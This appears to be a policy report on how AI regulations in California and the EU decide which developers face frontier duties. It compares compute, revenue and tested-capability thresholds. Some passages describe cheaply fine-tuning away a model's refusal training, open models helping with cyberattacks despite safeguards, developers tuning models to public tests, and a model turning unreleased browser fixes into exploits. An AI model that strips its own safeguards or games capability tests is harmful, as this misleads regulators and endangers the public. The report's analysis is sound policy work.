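Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs for broad capabilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Developers still need their own reinforcement learning to build strong reasoning, and leading companies can withhold their best models or sell them only to chosen customers. The savings can be much larger for a narrow ability. On a mathematics benchmark, distillation reduced the compute needed by several orders of magnitude.

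Evidence that small developers cannot match the frontier overall is weak evidence that they cannot match it on a task that poses catastrophic risk. Someone who wants to attack a power grid needs a model that is good at a few things, whereas a startup competing with OpenAI needs one that is good at almost everything.

Distillation also has a limit that benefits the public, because a developer cannot collect answers that the teacher model refuses to give. Distillation may be one reason Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did much worse than leading American models on offensive cyber tasks in a joint British and American government test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It still beat the best earlier open model, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

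### Whether a modified model brings duties

Instead of distilling a model, a startup can modify a published one directly. Under the SB 53 definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces, a lightly modified copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model, because the compute used to train the original counts. The startup probably does not become a frontier developer, since that depends on the computing power it has used or intends to use. The FRONTIER Act omits this wording about the developer's own computing power, so the startup has a weaker argument under that act that it is not a frontier developer.

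If a startup distills a larger "teacher" model, nothing in California's text adds the teacher's training compute to the startup's total, because the new model is not a modified version of the teacher. The text also doesn't mention the compute used to generate the teacher's answers. The EU's preamble does count compute used to generate synthetic data, but this is usually far less than the compute used to train the teacher.

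The EU has a separate test for modified models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This test is only indicative. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, and the original model poses systemic risk, the company uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The Commission expected few modifications to be that large.

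The table applies both laws to five startups. It covers only duties that would follow from training or modifying the model.

| What the startup does | Its own compute | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B | 10^22 | None | None |
| Fine-tunes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 | 10^22 | Probably none | None |
| Adds reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, estimated at 9.7 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | None | New provider, probably with systemic-risk duties |
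| Heavily retrains an open model trained with 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | Probably none |
| Distils a closed model into a small open one | 8 × 10^20 | None | None |

The EU's one-third threshold oddly lets a startup add more compute before it has duties if the original developer used more. For an original model trained with 10^27 operations, a third is more than three times California's whole threshold.

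Both approaches also miss the removal of refusal training, which may be the modification that matters most. AISI notes that developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Reversing it takes very little compute, and the person who does it has no duties as a frontier developer. The modified model has no new knowledge, but it is more useful to an attacker than the original.

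### How far open models trail

A startup that downloads the best open-weight model is only as far behind the frontier as that model is. The lag of open models is therefore a better guide to the capabilities available to small developers than the lag of models they train from scratch. It doesn't measure how well small developers train models, because large companies such as Alibaba publish some of the leading open models.

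Epoch AI measured how far open models lag behind the best models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score by the method of Ho and colleagues. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

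AISI tested models' cyber abilities on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that require an expert, with five attempts at each. It also tested the models on simulated networks such as The Last Ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model at the time. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025.

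The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GLM-5.2 with its own tests (summarised in CAISI 2026). In October, Epoch AI published another estimate for cyber, based on GLM-5.3 and listed in its *Open-weight models*.

| Test | Open model | Roughly equal to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general | Best available, January to May 2026 | Earlier frontier models | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
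| CAISI, general | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Earlier closed models | 6 to 7 months |

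These figures probably understate the general gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which suggests their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so outsiders compare open models with an outdated frontier.

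AISI's results have other limits. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, and it tested only cyber ability, so its results don't cover biology. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI does not claim that open models will match those jumps as quickly. In its full evaluation, CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on cyber than the strongest closed models.

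Whether open models lag the frontier by four months or seven makes little difference to the law, which takes years to change. Their absolute capabilities matter more. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox, which the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users, into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The same abilities can help defenders. The company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach by OpenAI's systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

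Z.ai shows that a developer can build a highly capable model with comparatively little revenue and compute. According to its prospectus, it had revenue of about 312 million yuan (roughly $43 million) in 2024, less than a tenth of California's revenue threshold. Epoch AI estimates that it trained GLM-4.7, released in December 2025, with 4.4 × 10^24 operations. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model of June 2026, was also below the compute threshold unless Z.ai used more than 20 times as much compute to train it. California would also have trouble enforcing its law against a company in Beijing, but an American startup with the same revenue and compute would be exempt too.

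In Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2 on the index and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147.4, though Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 86 times as much training compute. The compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the model was inefficient for its size, so most pairs of models would differ by less. But a compute threshold anywhere between the two models' totals would have treated models of about equal ability differently.

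### How many models pass the thresholds

Some capable models stay below the thresholds, but a growing number pass them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Within a few years, many developers can reach a threshold that only the largest run could reach before.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and Mistral. Developers announced about two a month during 2024. Probably only about five developers have passed 10^26. Nobody outside the companies can give an exact count, because most no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI's table has no estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1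 Pro.

Two forecasts from 2025 suggest how quickly the number of models above compute thresholds could grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, projected 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26. These are 90% intervals that extend past trends in spending and in how developers divide compute between models. Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

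The number of developers will grow more slowly than the number of models, since one company can release many models. A safety framework covers a whole company, while each new model needs its own report, so a hundred models from ten companies would mean reviewing ten frameworks and a hundred model reports.

A model that has fallen behind the frontier can still be dangerous. The growth in coverage that critics of compute thresholds often call over-inclusion is therefore a mistake only if the original threshold was too low, or if society has become able to withstand what such models can do.

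### How the errors change over time

A fixed compute threshold won't keep covering either the same level of capability or the same share of the frontier, so a legislature updating one has to choose between those goals. If training efficiency improves 3 times a year, California would have to lower its threshold from 10^26 operations to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years to keep covering the same capability. Covering the same share of the frontier would instead require raising it to about 2 × 10^27, roughly 180 times the lower figure, if the compute used to train frontier models grows 4.5 times a year.

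Each way of drawing the line makes its own errors as time passes:

| Line | Whom it increasingly misses | Whom it increasingly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Developers who reach an older dangerous capability with less compute | Developers whose models are far behind the frontier |
| Compute threshold that rises with the frontier | The same developers, and others just below the new figure | Few, because the group stays small |
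| Compute threshold that falls with efficiency gains | Developers who distil or modify other companies' models | Startups and universities, including many with harmless models |
| Fixed revenue threshold | Small firms that can now afford a dangerous model | Firms that have grown but whose models are no more dangerous |
| Fixed research-spending threshold | Developers whose budgets now buy much more capability | Firms whose costs rise for other reasons, such as higher salaries |

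A threshold that rises with the frontier could keep the number of covered models manageable for a regulator. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. As the threshold rose, the rule would also stop covering older models whether or not they had become safe, as would higher thresholds under the FRONTIER Act.

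The financial tests change less visibly, because the dollar limit stays the same while the models a developer can train under it become more capable. The developer in the earlier example, with research spending just under $1 billion a year, could train a model using about 7 × 10^25 operations. If training efficiency triples each year, then after two years the same run would produce a model that takes about 6 × 10^26 operations to train today, and the developer would still count as small.

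When a law applies only to developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, as California's does for its heavier duties, a startup can avoid those duties because its methods are efficient or because its revenue is low. Each year, more startups with dangerous models will fall below both thresholds. Removing the revenue threshold would not extend the duties to a model like GLM-5.2 if its developer stayed below the compute threshold.

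## Drawing the line by tested capability

A law could exempt a developer, whatever its size or training compute, if tests have shown that its model lacks dangerous abilities. This would track risk more closely than any proxy does. It would cover a ten-person startup with a dangerous model and exempt a large company with a mediocre translation model. But nobody can apply such a rule until someone has tested the model, and the developer is usually best placed to do that.

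### What a capability threshold has to specify

A statute that simply exempted "models without dangerous capabilities" would leave developers guessing. A workable capability threshold has five parts:

- a named ability, such as helping someone without laboratory training to produce a virus;
- a test of that ability, with rules on matters such as whether the tester first removes the model's training to refuse harmful requests;
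- a pass mark, which sets the result at which the model counts as dangerous;
- a tester, who may work for the developer, a private laboratory or a government institute;
- a date for the test, such as the end of training or the month before release.

The trial of novices by Hong and colleagues shows how much an exemption can depend on the pass mark. Its 95% interval for the effect of AI on success at a typical task ran from a factor of 0.74 to 2.62. If a law exempted any model for which a trial found no statistically significant benefit to novices, the models in that trial would have been exempt. Developers could also improve their chances of exemption by running smaller trials, because a trial with fewer people is less likely to detect a real effect.

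A better rule would require the developer to show that any benefit is below some limit, such as a factor of 1.5. The same models would then fail, since the interval extends well past that limit. Even if AI had no estimated effect in a new trial, the trial would need roughly 370 participants instead of 153 to bring the top of the interval below 1.5. Few developers could run an eight-week trial of that size for every model. Developers would use cheaper substitutes, such as written questions or automated hacking tasks, which measure the danger less directly.

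### How capability compares with other thresholds

The expert report that California commissioned in 2024 sorts thresholds into four kinds. The table gives Bommasani and colleagues' examples and adds when a developer would know the result.

| Kind of threshold | Possible test for AI | Example from another field | When the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US firms with at most 10 employees need not keep certain injury records | Before training |
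| Cost | Training compute | Industrial plants need a permit if they could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Roughly, before training |
| Model | Score on finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU supervises online platforms with 45 million monthly users more closely | After release |

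Bommasani and colleagues recommend first choosing a kind of threshold that matches the law's purpose. Headcount or revenue may suit a law meant to protect young companies, while test results fit better if the aim is to prevent the misuse of particular abilities. Legislators should then consider how early a developer can know the result, how easily anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it.

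Capability does badly on the first two of these practical points but can do well on the third, because an outside laboratory with access to a model can repeat a test, whereas checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's chips. The report calls thresholds based on risk evaluations promising but raises the question of which evaluations are trustworthy enough to use. A model's score depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out its abilities, whereas a chemist testing a toy for lead gets much the same reading however badly the manufacturer wants to pass.

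Arnold and Bernardo (2025) wrote the comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* at LawAI but in their own names. They propose four more criteria for judging a threshold: how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is, and how well it adapts. They find that capability tracks risk more closely and adapts better, while compute is clearer and easier to measure. They conclude that a law should use both.

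### The cost of proving that a model is harmless

If a developer must test its model to qualify for an exemption, it still has to do some of the work the exemption was meant to spare it. Based on The Future Society's figures for a model trained with 10^24 operations, an exemption that required both internal testing and outside evaluation would save the developer only 44% of its €824,000 compliance cost.

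The saving depends on how demanding the test is. If a €50,000 set of automated tests were enough to clear a plainly weak model, its developer would avoid 94% of the cost. But cheap tests make more mistakes, so they work best for deciding which models need a closer look.

### The incentive not to look

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law covering only developers whose models had dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to investigate those properties or disclose them. This would be especially damaging because the public relies on the large developers for much of what it knows about the risks.

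Whether the incentive arises depends on what the law assumes about an untested model. Let k be the cost of testing, p the chance that the test finds a dangerous ability, and D the cost of the full duties. A developer that tests its model and accepts the result can expect to pay

k + p × D

If the law covers only models that someone has shown to be dangerous, a developer that does not test pays nothing. If it covers every model until its developer has shown it to be safe, that developer pays the full cost of the law's duties. Suppose testing costs $0.5 million, the duties cost $2 million, and the chance of finding a dangerous ability is 10%. A developer that tests then expects to pay $0.7 million in total. On average, it saves $0.7 million by not testing under the first rule and $1.3 million by testing under the second.

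Presuming coverage therefore answers much of the objection, but it gives the developer a reason to choose easy tests or make little effort to find what its model can do, because it now wants the model to pass. The developer may also ignore the law and hope that nobody notices. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers under a New York City law on hiring algorithms and found that only 18 had posted the audits the law called for. The law let employers decide whether it applied to them. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from this that a rule can fail when the regulated company alone decides whether the rule covers it. An independent tester, or at least a regulator who can repeat the test, would reduce both problems.

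Ball and Ramakrishnan's deeper objection is that experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and what evidence would reveal them, and one purpose of frontier rules is to find out. A law that covers developers only if their models have dangerous properties may therefore need knowledge that only covering them would produce. The objection is strong for a model's tendency to deceive its developers, which has no accepted test. It is weaker for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, which government institutes already measure and use to compare models. In a note, Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that a law might reasonably cover any developer whose model "clearly exhibits" highly dangerous capabilities, as long as the rule is written and applied with caution.

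Many capability tests will give unclear results. OpenAI, for example, treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was. A law needs a rule for such cases, and a presumption of coverage provides one by keeping the duties on any developer that cannot rule out the danger.

### Abilities that appear before or after the test

Testing just before release can be too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to assess. The developer may also use the model internally for months before selling it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites evidence that models in internal use can become dangerously capable before the public has access to them.

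Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring short tests during training. For example, a rule could require a developer to test at 10^25 operations, each time that total doubled, and at the end of training. A run of 10^26 operations would then need five tests. At $50,000 each, they would cost $250,000, a tiny part of the cost of the run. The developer could still miss an ability that emerged between two tests, but it would not have to wait months to discover it.

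Another problem is that a model can be changed after it is tested. When California's legislature considered SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that leaked specifications suggested OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, while the company said fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour with about 200,000. That is one token for every 65 million in the original training. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of every version that others might make by fine-tuning.

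Light fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and expose dangerous abilities it already has, without necessarily adding new ones. Tests of an open-weight model should therefore include a version that experts have deliberately modified. SB 1047 took this approach, counting abilities even if they appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to reveal them.

Testing models one at a time can also miss a danger that comes from combining them. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models: a very capable autonomous one with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker one that has such knowledge. Each might pass a test that the two together would fail. Testers could examine likely combinations within one company, but they could not try every combination of publicly downloadable models.

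### California's limited duty exemption

Early versions of SB 1047 let developers claim a "limited duty exemption" for models above the compute threshold. In the June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer qualified if it could give "reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. It had to allow a margin for safety and for later modifications. The hazardous capabilities included enabling the use of mass-casualty weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage.

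The original standard was stricter. It required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Under the June text, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

A developer could claim the exemption at either of two points:

1. Before training, it could determine that the new model would be no more capable in general than a suitable reference model. The reference had to be a model outside the bill that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or one that already had the exemption.
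2. After training, it could test the finished model under its own safety protocol and rely on the results.

In both cases the developer had to explain its decision to a new state office under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an honest mistake before training stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing the run and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. It could not use ignorance of a weakness in its test as an excuse if another developer of a comparable model had already identified that weakness.

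Supporters thought the first route would spare most companies any real work. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi reasoned that by the time a company trained a model for $100 million in 2026, someone else would already have trained a bigger one, so the company could use the exemption. This holds only if the bigger model had itself qualified for the exemption. If the leading models were dangerous, a follower could not use them as a reference, and the first route would have closed just as dangerous abilities began to spread. That is the right result for safety, but it would have made the exemption less generous than its supporters suggested.

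The committee removed the exemption in June 2024. It objected that developers had to assess a model before it existed, and quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called the rule a "catch-22" because a developer had to train the model to find out whether it qualified, but could not train it until it knew. But the bill's text allowed a developer without the exemption to train its model after taking the required precautions, such as protecting the weights and preparing a way to shut the model down, and then to claim the exemption after testing. The real problem was that a developer whose model turned out to be harmless would already have paid for many of the precautions.

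The committee's other reason was that the bill treated advanced models above the compute threshold as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. But compute is only a proxy for risk, and the committee accepted in the same analysis that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove "completely harmless". An exemption based on tests would have corrected the error of treating harmless models as risky.

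The first route's use of general capability was a better reason for concern, because a model trained heavily on virus sequences could be weaker than its reference model at most tasks and still be more dangerous in biology. Comparing the two models on each named danger would have avoided this problem.

### The EU's presumption and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act makes capability the formal test and uses training compute as a shortcut. Article 51, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators can evaluate with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations.

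A provider whose model is above that threshold can contest the classification. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can submit arguments when it notifies the Commission that the model has reached or will reach the threshold. It has to show that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments.

The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It considers the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the model's reach, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* requires the provider to give objective, detailed reasons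 that have arisen since the decision. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, as Mishcon de Reya notes.

The provider therefore has to produce evidence that a model above the threshold is safe, while the Commission has to produce evidence that a model below it is unsafe. This division is sensible if most dangerous models are above the threshold. It works less well when a startup trains a dangerous model with 2 × 10^24 operations, because the startup has no systemic-risk duty to test the model and the Commission may never hear of it. Outside researchers can test an open-weight model without the startup's help, so the scientific panel is more likely to notice an open model than a closed one.

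Another difficulty is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the frontier, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In late 2026, a provider with a model equal to gpt-5-thinking could argue that the leading models are far ahead of it. If the Commission accepted such arguments, the rebuttal would exempt models for being behind the frontier, whether or not they were safe.

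The EU's Code of Practice offers relief on better grounds, allowing lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has already assessed and found acceptable. For each type of risk, the company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, and the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. The company can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects. This resembles the first route in SB 1047, but the Code compares the models one risk at a time and after testing them.

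The company also needs to know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards. A large developer knows this about its own earlier models, but a startup releasing its first model has no earlier ones and may know little about a competitor's. The concession therefore helps established companies more than new ones, unless regulators or other developers publish enough detail about suitable reference models.

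### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

California's SB 53 now uses capability thresholds differently. It requires large frontier developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The requirement came from amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in July 2025. The amendments would also have required developers to disclose when a model passed one of their thresholds and what they did in response.

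These thresholds do not determine whom the law covers. A developer that finds a dangerous ability has to follow the framework it wrote, but it stays in the same legal tier. A developer could set its thresholds so high that its models never reach them, because the law does not specify how high they should be. Under the July version of the bill, developers would have explained how, if at all, they excluded models that posed no material catastrophic risk, which would have let each company write and publish its own exemption.

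The published thresholds are still useful evidence for legislators. If most large developers adopted the same biology test and similar pass marks, a regulator could apply that test to smaller developers too. Bommasani and colleagues see these frameworks as one possible way to agree on which risks to track and how to measure them. ARI would give the government more control. Every framework would have to meet federal minimum standards, and government teams would test models against its thresholds.

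### Testing in two stages

A law can combine the advantages of compute and capability by using compute to decide who has to test and the test results to decide who has the full duties. This fits Bommasani and colleagues' view of compute as a first filter, and Arnold and Bernardo favour capability tests as the second stage.

The first threshold can be lower than in a law that relies on compute alone, because exceeding it leads only to a test. Suppose 200 models exceed 10^25 operations, within the range that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2028, and ten of them are dangerous. A $50,000 screening test flags nine of the ten, along with 19 of the 190 harmless models. The 28 flagged models then get a full evaluation at $500,000 each. The total cost is $24 million, compared with $100 million for fully evaluating all 200.

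The screening test would also clear one of the ten dangerous models. A stricter pass mark might catch all ten but flag 57 harmless models, which would raise the total cost to about $44 million. A legislature that feared mass deaths would probably think the extra $20 million worth spending.

A startup with 30 employees and $5 million in revenue might plan to train a chatbot with 2 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of about $28 million on rented H100s. That is twice the law's first-stage threshold of 10^25 operations.

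1. The startup estimates its training compute and tells the regulator before training begins.
2. Before release, it runs the screening test on a copy of the model without refusal training. The model passes in biology but not in cyber.
3. An independent laboratory runs a full cyber evaluation. If it finds no dangerous ability, the startup only has to publish a model report and report serious incidents.
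4. If the laboratory confirms the danger, the startup takes on the full duties, whatever its revenue.

The two tests cost $550,000, about 2% of the computing bill. Full duties would cost $2 million a year, or 40% of the startup's revenue, so cost would again be a problem for the few startups with dangerous models. Helping those few with public money would cost less than helping every small firm. Under SB 53 the same startup has no frontier duties, even if the laboratory finds that its model can attack a power grid.

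Suppose a university spends about $2.8 million on computing to train a model on DNA sequences, using 2 × 10^24 operations. The model would fall below the general threshold, so the law also needs a lower one for biological models, such as the 10^23 operations in President Biden's order. Following the experiment that Black, Hanke and colleagues did with Evo 2, the university would screen the model by fine-tuning a copy on viruses that infect humans and measuring how well it predicted dangerous mutations. If the result was close to chance, the university could publish the weights. If it was above the pass mark, the university could continue its research but would have to secure the weights and give other scientists supervised access.

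The $50,000 screening test is about 2% of this university's computing cost. A model just above 10^23 operations costs about $140,000 to train, so the test would be 36% of that, more than most research grants could cover. If a government laboratory tested academic models for free, it would remove this cost for universities and gain experience with the models that regulators understand least.

Two-stage rules still miss dangerous models below the first threshold. A startup can distil a capable model with less than 10^21 operations, and a threshold low enough to catch it would make thousands of developers test harmless models. The EU's power to designate individual models is a better remedy. Government institutes could test the strongest open models whatever their training compute, as the British and American institutes did with GLM-5.2, and regulators could act on the results.

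Lawmakers must also decide how long an exemption lasts and who grants it. Arnold and Bernardo list these among the main choices, along with how much evidence a developer has to provide, whether the criteria are fixed or flexible, and whether the exemption is automatic. One of their examples is a model that has not contributed to a given risk after months of use. Such a record is reasonable evidence about frequent harms but weak evidence about rare ones. A model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe has about a 99.5% chance of not causing one in its first six months.

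### Keeping the line up to date

Any fixed threshold will become outdated, and a capability threshold has more parts to revise than a compute threshold. New abilities may become dangerous, developers may train their models to do well on known tests, and better defences may justify a more lenient pass mark.

Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They identify three obstacles: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend its own powers, and agencies may lack expertise. They propose that an agency with enough staff and access to experts hold reviews at predictable intervals, with notice and public comment. They would also put a purpose clause in the law. It might let a regulator extend coverage only to the most advanced models or those that materially increase a named risk, and require it to stop covering models it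 confidently believes are harmless.

California has twice considered such a power. The committee's version of SB 1047 would have let a state office raise or lower the compute thresholds every year from 2027, but not change the $100 million cost condition. The final bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, kept the yearly updates and assigned them to the state's Government Operations Agency. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have given the power to the attorney general. But if the attorney general found that poorer developers, or ones well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk, the only step available was to send the legislature a report and a proposal. This kept a major decision with elected legislators, but a new law could take a year or more, and open models have recently matched the cyber abilities of leading closed ones within about four to seven months.

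The EU gives its regulator more freedom. The Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold and amend the Annex XIII criteria without a new act of parliament.

Legislators could also draw the line by benchmark scores. The earliest versions of SB 1047 covered models expected to score as well as a 2024 model above the compute threshold. But according to the committee's analysis, the most advanced models of the time reached only about a tenth of that threshold, so developers would have had to compare their models with one that did not exist. The legislature removed the clause, and MultiState reports that supporters of regulation thought the narrower bill would become outdated sooner.

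A benchmark line would work better if it were based on an existing model and a specific danger. For example, it might cover any model that matched gpt-5-thinking on a set of biology tests, because OpenAI had judged that gpt-5-thinking needed safeguards. The line would then stay fixed as the frontier moved, and it would treat two equally capable models alike even if one had taken 86 times as much compute to train. A line set relative to the best current model would stop covering older models as the frontier moved, as a rising compute threshold does.

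ARI's proposal would begin by covering developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a workable definition based on capabilities, with technical help from CAISI. ARI does not say which abilities or tests the definition would use. It also presents the spending condition separately from the compute threshold. If the spending condition stayed in place, a startup that trained a dangerous model for $30 million would remain exempt even after regulators had learned to measure the danger.
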